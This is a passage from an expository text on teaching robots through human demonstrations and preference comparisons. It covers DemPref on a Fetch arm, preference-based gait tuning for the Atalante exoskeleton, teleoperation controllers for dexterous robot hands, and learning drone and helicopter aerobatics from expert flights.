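The program raises the probability of weights that give the demonstration a high score. The number β sets how heavily the program relies on the demonstrator. Bıyık and colleagues, who developed the method further, mostly set β to 0.02 so that one demonstration shifts the probabilities without fully determining the weights.

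Next, the program shows the person two movements and asks which she prefers. For each list of weights, it predicts her answer with the same kind of exponential formula as the backflip reward model, then multiplies the list's probability by the probability it had calculated for her actual answer. Suppose only two lists remain and are equally likely. She would choose movement A with probability 0.9 under the first list and 0.2 under the second. If she chooses A, the probability of the first list rises from 0.5 to 0.82, which is 0.9 / (0.9 + 0.2).

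In simulation, ten comparisons after one demonstration taught the weights as well as 20 comparisons without one on a Fetch arm, 30 in a driving simulator and 35 in a game about landing a spacecraft. Three demonstrations did worse than one on the Fetch arm, though still better than none. Palan and colleagues attribute this to the poor quality of the demonstrations on that task. A planning program produced these demonstrations, so the result shows the harm that poor demonstrations can do but doesn't measure how well people steer.

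Bıyık and colleagues also prove that, within their model of the person, giving the demonstration first yields at least as much information as giving it last. The demonstration itself is equally informative at either time, but the program can choose better questions after seeing it.

### The study on the Fetch arm

Palan and colleagues tested DemPref with 15 people, six of whom had experience in robotics. Each person trained a physical Fetch arm in two ways, in varying order. With demonstrations only, they gave five, from which the program inferred a reward by inverse reinforcement learning. With DemPref, they gave one demonstration and answered 15 questions. The researchers had chosen these amounts so that a simulated user would teach the weights about equally well either way. Participants gave demonstrations by moving the gripper with a keyboard while software coordinated the joints, so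 they did not have to use the seven sliders even when giving five demonstrations.

The computer then trained a policy in simulation on each learned reward. Participants watched the physical arm make three attempts with each policy, in scenes different from the one used for teaching. They judged that the arm did the task better with the DemPref policy, and they preferred DemPref for training a robot on a similar task (p = 0.0201 for both). If people had no real preference, a result this lopsided would come up about one time in fifty.

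The arm trained on demonstrations alone often did not even reach for the target. The researchers found that in several cases the inferred reward gave too much weight to staying away from the block. In one test scene the block stood closer to the robot, and the arm would lose more reward by passing it than it would gain by reaching the target. Palan and colleagues expect that better features and more varied practice scenes would have prevented this.

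The study therefore mixes two problems, clumsy steering and too few practice scenes. It also had no condition with comparisons alone, so it is good evidence for adding comparisons to a demonstration but weaker evidence for replacing demonstrations with them.

Participants also did not rate DemPref as significantly easier to use than the other system (p = 0.297), although many had struggled with the keyboard. The expected benefit of giving four fewer demonstrations did not show up clearly, though with 15 people this does not mean the systems were equally easy. One reason was that the program took about 45 seconds to generate each question, or about 11 minutes for 15 questions, and several participants complained about the wait. The wait came from computation, so a faster program would reduce it. Bıyık and colleagues later prepared 500,000 random pairs of movements in advance, so that the program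 only had to search a list.

Another participant struggled to tell what the two movements were supposed to show. Bıyık and colleagues traced such confusing questions to how the program chose them. It looked for pairs where either answer seemed equally likely, on the assumption that an unpredictable answer would be informative. Two identical movements fit this rule perfectly, but the program learns nothing from the answer, and it learns almost nothing when the movements differ by only a centimetre.

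Their remedy subtracts the person's own uncertainty from the program's:

value of a question = H(answer) − average over *w* of H(answer | *w*).

H is entropy, which measures uncertainty in bits. A fair coin toss has an entropy of one bit, and a certain outcome has none. If two movements are identical, neither the program nor the person can predict the answer, so the question is worth 1 − 1 = 0 bits. A question is worth one bit if the program cannot predict the answer at all but the person is certain of it. The earlier question about movement A is worth 0.99 − 0.60, or about 0.4 bits.

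Twelve people then each answered 30 questions about the Fetch arm's movements, 15 chosen by each rule, in shuffled order. They rated the questions chosen by the new rule significantly easier. The new rule also produced fewer pairs that people could not tell apart, but the reduction was significant only in two simulated tasks, not on the Fetch arm.

### One bit at most

A person's choice between two movements gives the program at most one bit of information, enough to cut a set of equally likely possibilities in half. The number of choices needed depends on how many things the program has to learn.

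If a program has to learn one unknown weight between 0 and 1, the answer to a well-chosen question shows whether the weight is above or below 0.5. Each further answer halves the remaining range, so four answers narrow it to one sixteenth of its original width. Six unknown weights, each learned to the same precision, have 16⁶ possible combinations, or about 16.8 million. Each answer still removes half of them, so the program needs at least 24 answers. Spread evenly over the six weights, one answer narrows each range by only 11 per cent, compared with 50 per cent for a single weight.

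The estimate of 24 questions, a bearable number, assumes perfect questions and a judge who never errs. If each answer gives 0.4 bits, as in the example, the program needs 60 questions. Later questions are also harder to answer, because once the program has rough estimates of the weights, the movements that would refine them look more and more alike. Bıyık and colleagues let the designer assign each question a penalty, such as the time it takes to answer, and the program stops when no remaining question is worth its penalty.

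This calculation does not depend on the number of joints. The Fetch arm has seven joints, but its reward had three weights, so 15 answers allowed at most five halvings for each weight. Comparisons free the person from coordinating the joints, but the number of questions grows with the number of things she might care about. A short list of features keeps that number down but leaves things out. If a user dislikes jerky movements and no feature measures jerkiness, no number of answers will teach the robot to move smoothly. Christiano and colleagues' neural network could learn from patterns that nobody had listed, but the backflip took 900 comparisons.

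People can also give more than one bit at a time. Three movements can be ranked in six ways, so a full ranking carries up to 2.6 bits, slightly more than picking the best of five (2.3 bits). In Palan and colleagues' simulations, rankings of three movements were as effective for learning the weights as picks of the best of five. But ranking is more work for the person, who also has to compare the second-best movement with the worst.

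### Choosing a gait by how it feels

An exoskeleton is a powered frame that a person wears. Atalante, made by Wandercraft, covers the lower body and has 12 motor-driven joints, three at each hip, one at each knee and two at each ankle. It can walk without crutches and carry a wearer whose legs are paralysed. Such a wearer cannot demonstrate a gait, and a recording of someone else walking would not show which gait is comfortable for her.

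An optimisation program computes Atalante's gaits in advance, so engineers did not need a recording to make it walk. The program applies conditions that keep the exoskeleton stable and stores the gaits in a library by features such as step length and step duration. The wearer's comparisons serve only to choose among gaits that already work, which is a much smaller job than teaching the Hopper to flip from random movement. The wearer still has to judge comfort, because no instrument measures it. For many exoskeletons, engineers minimise the energy the wearer spends, but Atalante does not require its wearer to make any effort, and measurements of energy use did not show which gaits people liked.

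Tucker, Novoseller and colleagues (2019), in *Preference-Based Learning for Exoskeleton Gait Optimization*, asked wearers to compare gaits instead. Their method, CoSpar, relies on the assumption that gaits with similar settings feel similar. It treats comfort as an unknown smooth curve over settings such as step length, and tracks how probable different curves are. For each trial, the program draws a curve at random, giving more probable curves a better chance, and runs the gait at its peak. This way it tries both gaits that look good so far and gaits that have little data. The wearer walks until she can say whether she likes this gait more or less than the previous one, and the program updates the probabilities. The researchers limited her to comparing two consecutive gaits because people had trouble remembering more.

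The wearer can also suggest a change, such as a slightly longer step. The program records this as another comparison, in which she preferred the longer step to the one she just tried. In simulation, such suggestions always sped up learning.

Three able-bodied people each tried 20 gaits, chosen from 15 step lengths between 8 and 18 centimetres. Each then walked with three step lengths that the program had predicted to be the best, middling and worst, in random order and without knowing which was which. All three people ranked them as predicted, which would happen by luck about once in 216 times. However, the three gaits were far apart in predicted comfort, so the test did not show that the program could find fine differences. One of the three repeated the experiment with two pairs of settings, step length with duration and step length with width, and her rankings again matched the predictions.

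CoSpar became too slow as settings were added, because it updated its estimates for every possible gait after each answer. With ten values per setting, two settings give a hundred gaits and six give a million. *Human Preference-Based Learning for High-dimensional Optimization of Exoskeleton Walking Gaits* (Tucker, Cheng and colleagues, 2020) reports that the delay became inconvenient with four settings and the calculation impractical with five or more. The paper's revised method, LineCoSpar, draws a random line through the space of settings, passing through the best gait found so far, and considers only the gaits on that line and those the wearer has already tried or suggested. It draws a new line for each trial. The calculation then takes about the same time however many settings there are, but the wearer must still give enough answers for the method to find a good gait among a million.

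Six able-bodied people who had never worn an exoskeleton tried LineCoSpar with six settings: step length, duration, width and height, and how far the pelvis rolled sideways and tilted forwards. Each walked with 30 gaits in about an hour, which gave at most 29 comparisons, plus suggestions. The researchers then had each person compare the predicted best gait with four random ones, without telling them they were doing so. Four people preferred the predicted gait every time, one preferred it three times out of four, and one only once. That is 20 out of 24 comparisons, or 83 per cent, where guessing would give half. *User preference optimization for control of ankle exoskeletons* reports that wearers of a smaller device preferred the learned settings to random ones 88 per cent of the time, after fewer than 50 questions. Both tests show that the method found a better gait than a random one, but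 not whether an even better gait existed.

The six wearers also had different preferences. A measure that favours keeping the body's weight steadily over the supporting foot predicted all of one wearer's test choices. A measure that favours more dynamic walking predicted only one eighth of her choices, but all the choices of two others. A recording of one comfortable walker would therefore have suited some of them badly, however accurately the exoskeleton reproduced it.

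In practice, the alternative is often for an expert to adjust the settings by hand. Tucker's (2023) doctoral thesis, *Enabling Robust and User-Customized Bipedal Locomotion on Lower-Body Assistive Devices*, applied the same approach to turning on the spot, which had six settings of its own. After 100 trials, the program arrived at nearly the same angle and step durations as an expert had after about two months of tuning. The two solutions differed in how high the feet rose and how far the exoskeleton shifted the wearer's weight forwards or back.

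### Wearers with paraplegia

Nearly all of this evidence comes from people who can walk. Tucker's thesis also reports trials with two people who have complete motor paraplegia, the kind of wearer Atalante was built for. One had used the exoskeleton for over 300 hours and the other for fewer than 30. They chose among gaits that varied in step length, steps per minute, and the forward or backward shift of the wearer's weight. The gaits came from a library certified for clinical use in Europe.

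On the first day, each person tried 15 gaits, compared them, and labelled them "very bad", "bad", "neutral" or "good". The program used the labels to avoid gaits that would feel unsafe or uncomfortable. This matters because an exoskeleton's wearer has to walk in every gait she judges, whereas someone judging a video of the Hopper is in no danger when it falls. On the second day, the program searched for the best gait, with 15 trials for one person and 25 for the other. The operator decided when to stop. Each person then walked once more in the gait that the program predicted they would like best. Neither knew that it was the predicted favourite, and both labelled it "good".

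This shows that people with paraplegia can do the judging, but it is a weak test of the result because there was only one trial each, with no random gait for comparison, and Tucker does not report how many other gaits would also have earned the top label. A complete spinal injury usually takes away feeling in the legs as well as movement, so these wearers probably judged by balance and by what they felt in the upper body. They might not notice a badly placed foot or a chafing strap, and tests with able-bodied volunteers cannot reveal this problem.

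### What each judgement costs the wearer

The trials were also physically demanding. The two wearers with paraplegia needed a five-minute break every 20 minutes to avoid pressure sores, and their sessions took two days. Baek, Park and Kim (2026), in *Context-Continuous Preference Learning for Exoskeleton Personalization*, note that fatigue and safety limit how many settings anyone can try, more so when a device must suit several walking speeds or loads. They therefore tested whether answers given at one speed could help at a neighbouring one.

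Their data came from nine healthy adults who wore a powered ankle or elbow device. The researchers used all of each person's answers to estimate how comfort varied with the settings, then checked how closely a program could match this estimate with only five settings tried in each condition. When the program treated every condition separately, the correlation was 0.644 for the ankle and 0.476 for the elbow. When it shared answers between similar conditions, the correlations rose to 0.720 and 0.526. They estimated that matching these figures without sharing would have taken about eight trials per condition for the ankle and six for the elbow. Baek and colleagues found this gain by reanalyzing answers already collected, and have yet to show that sharing helps while a person is wearing the device. In their simulations, sharing made the estimates worse when preferences changed abruptly from one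 condition to the next.

A wearer's judgement can also change while the gait stays the same. In *The Impact of Gait Pattern Personalization* (2025), a small pilot study, unimpaired people walked in an exoskeleton with a gait fitted to their body, a standard gait and a random one. They noticed little difference among the three, but generally rated the last gait they tried as more comfortable and natural than the first, regardless of which gaits these were. This was apparently because they had got used to the machine. In CoSpar and LineCoSpar, the wearer says whether each gait is better than the one before, so growing familiarity could bias the answers towards the newer gait, particularly for first-time wearers. Asking more questions would not average out this bias. LineCoSpar's volunteers were free to repeat a gait, and letting wearers retry the earlier gait before they answer would help,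 though they would have to walk more.

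## Robot hands

A person can turn a small cube over with the fingers of one hand, without looking at it. Some fingers hold the cube while another lifts off, moves to a new spot and takes over part of the load, so that the next finger can move. Roboticists call this *finger gaiting*. The same person will usually drop the cube if she has to turn it by controlling a robot's hand. In *DexterityGen* (Yin, Wang and colleagues, 2025), two people tried this kind of task with large and small objects and with the robot's hand facing up or down. After 30 minutes of practice, they made 20 attempts in each of the four conditions, and all 80 failed. The object stayed in the hand for less than 5 per cent of the available time.

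These users wore a glove that measured their finger movements, and a program passed those movements on to all 16 joints of the robot's hand. They therefore had enough controls, unlike someone operating a robot arm with only a joystick.

### From human fingers to robot fingers

Many research hands have 16 joints on four fingers, and some have 22 on five. Even a five-fingered hand differs from the operator's in the length of its finger segments, the placement of its joints and how far each joint bends, so a program cannot simply copy her joint angles. Retargeting instead looks for robot joint angles *q* that put the robot's fingers in a similar arrangement to hers. A typical program minimises

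Σ ‖*v*(human) − *v*(robot, *q*)‖².

Each *v* is an arrow between two points on the hand, for example from the wrist to a fingertip. Many times a second, the program measures the arrows on her hand and adjusts the robot's joints so that its arrows match hers as closely as the joint limits allow.

The formula does not include the cube. An error of a few millimetres hardly matters when the robot waves, but it can lift the thumb off the cube or push the cube out of the grip. Yin and colleagues also found that an object's motion was very sensitive to the shape of the fingertips. Human fingertips are smooth and soft, while robot fingers often have rough edges, so the operator's experience of rolling a cube between finger and thumb may mislead her.

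The formula leaves out forces too. Most of these hands run under position control, which means that the computer sets a target position and the motor pushes harder the further the finger is from it. For a finger resting on a cube, this gives roughly

force = *K* × (target position − actual position),

where *K* is a stiffness that the engineer chooses. The robot's finger cannot enter the cube, so the operator squeezes by moving her own finger to where the inside of the cube would be. If she goes twice as deep, the robot presses twice as hard. She has to judge this depth by eye, because she has nothing solid between her own fingers, and the robot's fingers often hide the points of contact from the camera. Zhang, Yuan and colleagues (2025), in *KineDex*, report that an operator who steered a robot hand through a headset frequently crushed a paper cup. Only 9 of 20 attempts to move the cup succeeded.

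Delay also makes a robot hand harder to control. A person takes about a fifth of a second to react to something she sees, and in that time a falling cube drops 20 centimetres. Cameras, retargeting and motors add further delays. *From One Hand to Multiple Hands* (2022) tested a simulated hand with the same proportions as the operator's own, which made retargeting during the task unnecessary. An operator using it could collect about 60 demonstrations an hour of moving an object to a target, compared with 10 using a standard robot hand. One reason was that retargeting to the standard hand took an unpredictable amount of time, which made its next movement harder to predict. Engineers cannot fit a physical hand to each operator in this way.

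### Moving the robot's fingers directly

An operator can avoid retargeting by moving the robot's fingers with her own, as she would guide a robot arm by hand. In KineDex, she slips her fingers through straps on the backs of the robot's four fingers and feels the resistance when they meet an object. The robot's thumb does not match hers, so she moves it with her other hand.

Zhang and colleagues compared direct guidance with headset steering on five tasks, with 20 attempts at each task per method. Guidance succeeded in 98 of 100 attempts and steering in 39. The two methods did almost equally well at picking up a bottle, with 20 successes for guidance and 19 for steering, but guidance succeeded 18 times at plugging in a charger and steering never did. A guided demonstration took about half as long as a steered one for pressing a syringe and less than a third as long for picking up the bottle.

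The later paper *DexTac* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) credits KineDex with larger gains: a 4.7-fold cut in demonstration time and a rise in success from 46.7 to 96.7 per cent. These percentages match the results for the bottle, the cup and the charger alone (28 and 58 successes out of 60). Including the bottle cap and the syringe, where steering also did badly, would lower the 46.7 per cent. The published abstract of *KineDex* claims only that guidance was "over twice as fast".

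None of the five tasks required the fingers to turn a loose object, and the hand in this comparison had only six degrees of freedom. Guiding a hand with 16 or 22 joints through finger gaiting would be much harder, because the operator would have to move many small joints independently while the object rests on them.

Guided recordings also need repair before a robot can learn from them. The camera films the operator's hands, which will be absent when the robot works alone. Policies trained on unedited video failed in all 180 trials across nine tasks, so the researchers used a program to paint the hands out. The recorded finger positions do not show how hard the operator pressed, because a finger on a rigid bottle is in the same place whether it grips or only touches. KineDex therefore records the force at each fingertip. The policy learns to predict this force, and the controller produces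 it by setting a target position slightly inside the object. Policies succeeded in 74 per cent of trials with this step and 17 per cent without it.

For some tasks, it also matters where on the fingertip the pressure falls. *DexTac* trained policies to press syringes of three sizes and tested each policy 60 times. A policy without touch data never succeeded. One that controlled force succeeded 36 times, with the thumb often slipping off the plunger, and one that also controlled the location of the pressure succeeded 55 times. An operator who guides the robot's fingers provides both force and location without thinking about it, but a glove that only measures how her fingers move through empty air cannot capture either.

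*DexDirect* (Kim, Wang and colleagues, 2026) combined guidance with retargeting. The operator drags the robot's arm by a handle with her left hand, while a webcam tracks the fingers of her right hand and a program retargets their movements to the robot's hand. Ten first-time users collected 481 successful demonstrations with this system, 151 with one that tracked a phone and 28 with one that relied on cameras alone, given equal time with each. They found direct guidance less mentally demanding but more physically tiring.

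All three systems mapped the user's finger movements to the robot's in the same way, so the difference came from how users moved the arm. Some of the clumsiness that people blame on robot hands therefore comes from difficulty positioning the hand. The tasks included pulling out a Jenga block, unplugging a USB device and typing three letters, which need little independent finger movement. Even so, users of the best system typed the letters correctly in only 71 per cent of attempts.

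### Gloves, exoskeletons and force feedback

Other engineers have improved the equipment the operator wears. *Bimanual Dexterity for Complex Tasks* (2025) describes a system for two arms and two hands with more than 50 degrees of freedom. The operator wears motion-capture gloves and moves a pair of "teacher arms" that the robot's arms follow. On complex tasks, the system produced better data in less time than one built on Apple's Vision Pro headset and another built on SteamVR tracking.

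A hand exoskeleton uses linkages to measure the angles of the operator's fingers. Some exoskeletons and gloves, such as the open-source DOGlove from 2025, also push back when the robot touches something, which directly addresses the missing sense of touch. Kim and colleagues point out that many exoskeletons need fitting to each operator, and that even a design that fits everyone has to change for a new robot hand. Yin and colleagues consider a simple vibration too crude to convey the shape of a contact. Zhang and colleagues judged that exoskeletons with force feedback collected data about as efficiently as ordinary teleoperation. All of these critics were presenting their own alternatives, so a direct test of a good force-feedback glove on finger gaiting would be more convincing than their remarks.

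### Coarse commands and a trained controller

In DexterityGen, the operator gives a rough command. A controller trained in simulation turns it into finger movements that keep hold of the object, so the operator does not have to get every movement right.

To train the controller, Yin and colleagues had a program search for stable ways to hold each simulated object, over 100,000 for most of them. Reinforcement learning then produced policies that could move an object from one grasp to a nearby one. These policies generated ten billion steps of data, equal to 31.7 years of practice. A generative model learned from the data which fingertip movements are likely in a given state of the hand. When an operator takes over, the controller draws its next movement Δ*x* with a probability that, in simplified form, is

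P(Δ*x*) ∝ *p*(Δ*x* | state) × exp(−α ‖Δ*x* − Δ*x*(operator)‖²).

The first factor favours movements that occurred often in the simulated practice, where the policies learned to keep hold of objects. The second favours movements close to the operator's command, and α sets how closely the hand follows her. If α is too small, the hand holds on to the cube but does not turn it as she wants. If α is too large, the hand carries out her mistakes and drops the cube.

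With this help, the two users succeeded in 9 to 13 of 20 attempts in the four conditions where they had always failed. When a user mistakenly moved a supporting finger away, the controller kept that finger on the object. Longer tasks remained difficult. In 20 attempts to tighten a bolt with a screwdriver, users turned the tool the right way 16 times, got it into a working grip 11 times, lined it up with the bolt 5 times and tightened the bolt 3 times.

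*Towards Human-level Dexterous Teleoperation* (Li, Chen and colleagues, July 2026) presents TeleDexter, which also takes the object's position into account. Motion-capture cameras track the operator's fingertips and an object with markers on it, which she apparently turns in her own hand. The controller then tries to arrange the robot's fingertips and the robot's object in the same way.

The training data for each object were about 50 minutes of recordings of people handling it, adapted to the robot's hand. Making the simulated hand follow a recording frame by frame worked badly, because the robot's fingers often cannot hold an object at every moment the way a person's do. Li and colleagues therefore picked separate moments from the recordings as subgoals, and the fingers could reach each one in any way. In the final training setting, the hand had to bring the object to within 1 centimetre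 and 10 degrees of the subgoal and every fingertip to within 3 centimetres. It had to stay there briefly before it received the next subgoal. With a simulated screwdriver, policies trained on subgoals reached an average of 178 in a row, while policies trained frame by frame reached fewer than 3.

In the physical tests, plain retargeting turned a cylinder in 1 of 15 trials, a block in 4 and a bunny figure in none. TeleDexter turned them in 12, 12 and 10. Across these three tasks and four with tools (hammer, brush, screwdriver and light bulb), TeleDexter succeeded 75 per cent of the time, compared with 6 per cent for plain retargeting. With plain retargeting, operators could pick the objects up but usually failed when the fingers had to turn them or change their grip. The researchers had wrapped the objects in bandage tape to give the fingers more friction, so bare metal or plastic would probably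 be harder to handle.

*DexFLEX* (Wan, Lai and colleagues, 2026) added touch sensors to the robot's fingertips. Its controller generates several possible next movements, some starting from the operator's command and others based only on the current state of the hand. One network predicts how each movement would change the contacts between the fingers and the object, and another uses these predictions and the command to choose a movement. If the operator lifts the finger carrying most of a tool's weight, the controller can choose a slightly different movement that keeps that finger in place until another has taken over. The touch sensors accounted for a good part of the improvement in the physical tests, where the success rate was 78 per cent with them and 59 per cent without.

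| Study | Joints in the hand | Tasks | Plain retargeting | With the controller |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Yin and colleagues | 16 | Turning objects, 80 attempts | 0% | 55% |
| Li and colleagues | 22 | Turning three objects, 45 attempts | 11% | 76% |
| Wan and colleagues | 16 | Six tool tasks, 120 attempts | 29% | 78% |

These percentages are not a fair comparison of the three controllers, because the studies used different hands, tasks and tracking systems. Both 2026 teams also tested their own versions of DexterityGen's controller, which succeeded in 52.5 per cent of attempts for Wan and colleagues and in none for Li and colleagues. Some of this gap may exist because another team's system is hard to rebuild. The improvement over plain retargeting within each study is more reliable, though Yin and colleagues and Wan and colleagues each had only two operators.

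### Whether this is still a human demonstration

An operator who uses one of these controllers is still demonstrating in the ordinary sense, because she steers the robot through the task while a computer records it. She decides what the robot does and when, but the controller produces some of the recorded finger movements.

Wan and colleagues measured the difference between the commanded and executed movements, relative to the size of the command. The difference was small while the operator carried or aligned a tool, and rose when the robot struck something, let go or changed its grip. Plain teleoperation fails at these same moments, so the controller contributes most to the recording in the parts of the task that people find hardest to demonstrate.

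The controller also limits what an operator can demonstrate. When a DexterityGen user opened her palm, the robot's hand kept holding the object, so the researchers switched the controller off to release it. This keeps a beginner from dropping things, but it would also hinder a skilled operator who wanted to toss the cube and catch it on another side.

Whether this matters for learning depends on what the learner copies. Li and colleagues trained policies on 50 TeleDexter recordings per task. In 15 trials per task, the policies succeeded 11 times at driving nails, 7 times at installing a light bulb and 6 times at sweeping with a brush. Wan and colleagues had their policy predict only fingertip movements and kept using DexFLEX to carry them out. With 50 demonstrations per task, this succeeded in 46.7 per cent of trials, compared with 13.3 per cent for a policy that predicted every joint command.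 In this setup, the learner mostly needs to copy the human part of the demonstration, which is where the fingers should go next.

These systems learn to keep hold of the object through reinforcement learning in simulation, with rewards that engineers could write. TeleDexter adds recordings of people turning objects in their own hands, a skill people can demonstrate very well. The systems therefore overcome a bad interface by combining human guidance with machine practice, and none of them requires anyone to compare two attempts.

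### Turning a cube without demonstrations

Engineers don't need the operator if they can write a reward for the whole task. Such a reward is fairly easy to write for turning a cube. The program measures the angle between the cube's current orientation and the desired one, rewards the hand for reducing that angle, and penalises the hand for dropping the cube.

In 2018 OpenAI trained a simulated five-fingered hand to turn a block this way, without demonstrations, and then used the learned policy on a physical hand. A simulator never gets friction, weight and motor response exactly right, so the researchers varied them at random during training, and the policy learned to cope with many slightly different hands and blocks. In 2019 they extended the approach to a Rubik's Cube. A conventional program worked out the solution, and the learned policy turned the cube and its faces. The hand solved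 60 per cent of cubes that needed 15 turns, but only 20 per cent of the most difficult scrambles.

Yin and colleagues describe the drawbacks of this approach. Simulated camera images differ from real ones, and a later project used five million rendered images to train a policy to rotate a single object. Long tasks also need complicated rewards. A reward for using a screwdriver has to cover picking it up, turning it round, fitting it to the screw and tightening, and must not give the robot credit for repeating one step.

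Language models can write some of these rewards. Eureka, a 2023 system by Ma, Liang and colleagues, works much like the ICPL system that taught a simulated humanoid to jump, but the model revises its reward code using training results instead of a person's choice of videos. Its rewards outperformed those of human experts on 83 per cent of 29 simulated tasks. Eureka also taught a simulated hand to spin a pen, a trick that many people cannot do. The hand first learned to turn the pen to arbitrary orientations and then practised the sequence of orientations that makes up a spin.

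Physical hands are harder to train than simulated ones. In *Lessons from Learning to Spin "Pens"* (2024), Wang, Yuan and colleagues first trained a policy in simulation using information a real robot lacks. They used its movements to train a second policy that relied on the robot's own sensors. They also replayed the simulated movements on the real hand and used the recordings to adjust the second policy. With fewer than 50 of these recordings, it learned to rotate more than ten pen-like objects through several turns. The recordings served as demonstrations, although the movements came from the policy trained in simulation.

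### A few demonstrations and then practice

Even a poor demonstration can save a great deal of trial and error, because it shows roughly how to succeed. In 2017, Rajeswaran and colleagues combined demonstrations with reinforcement learning on a simulated hand with 24 degrees of freedom. Their method first trained a policy to copy about 25 demonstrations, then improved it by reinforcement learning, with an extra term that kept it close to the demonstrations at first and faded as training went on. The policy learned tasks such as opening a door and using a hammer in the equivalent of a few hours of robot time, much faster than with reinforcement learning alone.

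In HIL-SERL, a method for physical robots that Luo, Xu and colleagues published in 2024, a person gives a few demonstrations, then takes over briefly when the robot gets stuck during practice. A network that recognises success in camera images supplies the reward. After one to two and a half hours of practice, the robots performed most tasks almost without failure. They were on average 1.8 times as fast as policies trained by imitation, which tend to copy the operator's hesitations along with her movements. The results show that a robot can become faster than the person who taught it, but not that the method can teach finger gaiting, because these robots had simple grippers.

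### Comparisons on robot hands

Reinforcement learning with hand-written rewards can train robot hands to do tasks, but the movements often look unnatural. In 2023, Ding, Chen and colleagues tried to fix this using human comparisons and no demonstrations, in *Learning a Universal Human Prior for Dexterous Manipulation from Human Preference*. The study covered 20 simulated tasks for a pair of hands. People watched videos of different policies and chose the behaviour that looked more human. The researchers used these choices to train one reward model for all the tasks and used it to fine-tune the policies. The hands then moved more like human hands, including on tasks that had not contributed any comparisons.

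The comparisons taught the hands a style of movement, while the rewards for each task defined success. This makes sense because a formula can measure whether a cube has reached the right orientation but can't easily measure whether the fingers moved naturally. Comparisons could probably teach the turning too, since a judge can tell which of two attempts got further, but a few lines of code already measure that.

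Judges have more trouble with force, which neither they nor operators can see on video. Judges have also misjudged whether a simulated hand was holding an object. Showing touch-sensor readings next to the video might help, though judges would have to learn what a good grip looks like on a graph.

### Which hand tasks people can now demonstrate

People can demonstrate many everyday hand tasks, such as plugging in a charger or pressing a syringe, if they can move the robot's fingers directly. The operator still has to spend time on this and use a second hand for the thumb, and the video has to be edited.

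Turning an object within the hand was nearly infeasible with plain retargeting, both in DexterityGen's tests of 2025 and in TeleDexter's of 2026. A trained controller makes it feasible, but for each new object TeleDexter needs new recordings of people handling it and a newly trained controller. It also needs a room with motion-capture cameras. Li and colleagues also report that hammer blows can shift the tool in the robot's grip in a way that was absent from the controller's training. These requirements are manageable for a laboratory that wants a robot to handle one kind of screwdriver, but a household robot that handles hundreds of objects would need a controller that works for all of them.

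None of these teleoperation studies reports an operator making a robot hand spin a pen. The pen moves too fast for an operator to correct it by sight, and she cannot feel it. Some people can spin a pen with their own fingers, but the two robot hands that spin pens learned to do it in simulation.

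## Acrobatic drones, with car driving as a contrast

In a power loop, a drone flies a vertical circle and is upside down at the top. These drones are usually quadrotors, which have four propellers and take four commands: the total thrust, and how fast to roll, pitch and turn. Two thumbsticks that each move in two directions cover all four. A drone pilot therefore has enough controls, unlike someone steering a seven-joint arm with a joystick, but she has too little time to use them.

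A quadrotor can push only in the direction its propellers face, so it has to tilt before it can move sideways, and when it is upside down it can only push itself towards the ground. Flying round a circle of radius *r* at speed *v* requires an acceleration of *v*²/*r* towards the centre. At the top of a loop, gravity supplies exactly this acceleration when *v* = √(*rg*), where *g* is the acceleration of gravity. An upside-down drone flying slower than this falls inside the circle. In *Deep Drone Acrobatics*, Kaufmann, Loquercio and colleagues (2020) planned loops with a radius of 1.5 metres, for which this speed is 3.8 metres a second. They required a margin of 10 per cent and had the drone enter at 4.5 metres a second. At that speed a loop takes about two seconds, and at the bottom the propellers have to produce almost two and a half times the drone's weight in thrust.

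*Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) reports that expert pilots take an average of 220 milliseconds to respond to what they see. The drone covers a metre in that time, about a tenth of the loop, so a pilot has to give many commands from practice, before she can see whether the last ones worked. She watches through a camera on the drone and can't feel its accelerations, and a small mistake can wreck the drone.

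Kaufmann and colleagues wrote in 2020 that pilots need many years of practice to fly power loops and barrel rolls safely. *Learning Agile, Vision-based Drone Flight* (2023) repeats the claim, though neither gives figures. Only someone with this training can demonstrate a loop, and doing so takes an expert's time and puts the drone at some risk. Demonstrations of acrobatic flight are therefore scarce and expensive, but engineers had used them long before anyone tried comparisons.

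### Inferring the flight the pilot intended

Abbeel, Coates and Ng (2010), in *Autonomous Helicopter Aerobatics through Apprenticeship Learning*, used an expert's flights to teach a model helicopter flips, rolls, loops and whole airshows. The expert was Garett Oku, who could fly aerobatics even with helicopters he had never seen before, according to Live Science's *Robot Helicopter Teaches Itself How to Fly*. Like an acrobatic drone, a helicopter takes four commands, and its aerodynamics are harder to predict than an aeroplane's.

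Even he did not fly a manoeuvre perfectly. He recorded about ten attempts at each one, and the researchers kept the best five or so. They could not simply average these flights, because the attempts ran at different speeds. If one helicopter is upside down at a moment when another is upright, their average describes a position that neither pilot nor physics would produce. Abbeel and colleagues instead assumed that every recording was a distorted copy of a single flight that Oku had intended:

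recorded state at time *j* = intended state at time τ(*j*) + drift + random error.

The state includes the helicopter's position, orientation and speed, and the pilot's commands. The function τ matches each moment of the recording to a moment of the intended flight, and the drift term covers the helicopter's slow wandering from its spot. The program had to estimate both the intended flight and the matching. It started with an estimate of the intended flight, found the matching that best fitted each recording, used the matched recordings to improve the estimate, and repeated these steps. The intended flight also had to obey a model of the helicopter's physics. Oku could add what he knew about the manoeuvre, such as that a helicopter flipping on the spot should stay in one place.

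The program also learned from the recordings how the helicopter behaves. The researchers had built a rough physical model from 20 minutes of flight data, but during aerobatics its predictions of vertical acceleration were wrong by as much as 3*g*, partly because it left out the air that the helicopter sets moving. Once the recordings were aligned, the program could calculate the model's errors at each point of the manoeuvre and correct them there. A judge who only said which of two flips looked better could not have supplied this information.

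To fly the helicopter, the program used a reward that penalised departures from the inferred flight. Many versions of this reward worked, whereas the helicopter often could not follow flight paths that engineers had specified by hand. Teaching a new manoeuvre took less than an hour. The 2010 paper reports that the helicopter flew as well as the pilot and often better. *Learning for Control from Multiple Demonstrations* (Coates, Abbeel and Ng, 2008) had claimed that it exceeded his demonstrations in every case. The helicopter also learned "chaos", often considered the hardest manoeuvre, from recordings of ordinary flips.

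A machine can therefore outperform its demonstrator if his mistakes vary from one attempt to the next. If he makes the same mistake every time, the program treats it as intended, unless he knows about it and says so.

### A program as the demonstrator

In 2020, Kaufmann and colleagues produced acrobatic flights without a human pilot. An engineer first planned the manoeuvre as a path, with a circle in the middle and smooth curves leading into and out of it. A program called a model predictive controller then flew the path in simulation. At every step, it calculated the commands that would keep the drone closest to the path over the next few moments, then issued only the first. This works because a simulator can give the controller the drone's exact position, orientation and speed. On a real drone in a fast loop, the camera images blur and estimates of these values become unreliable.

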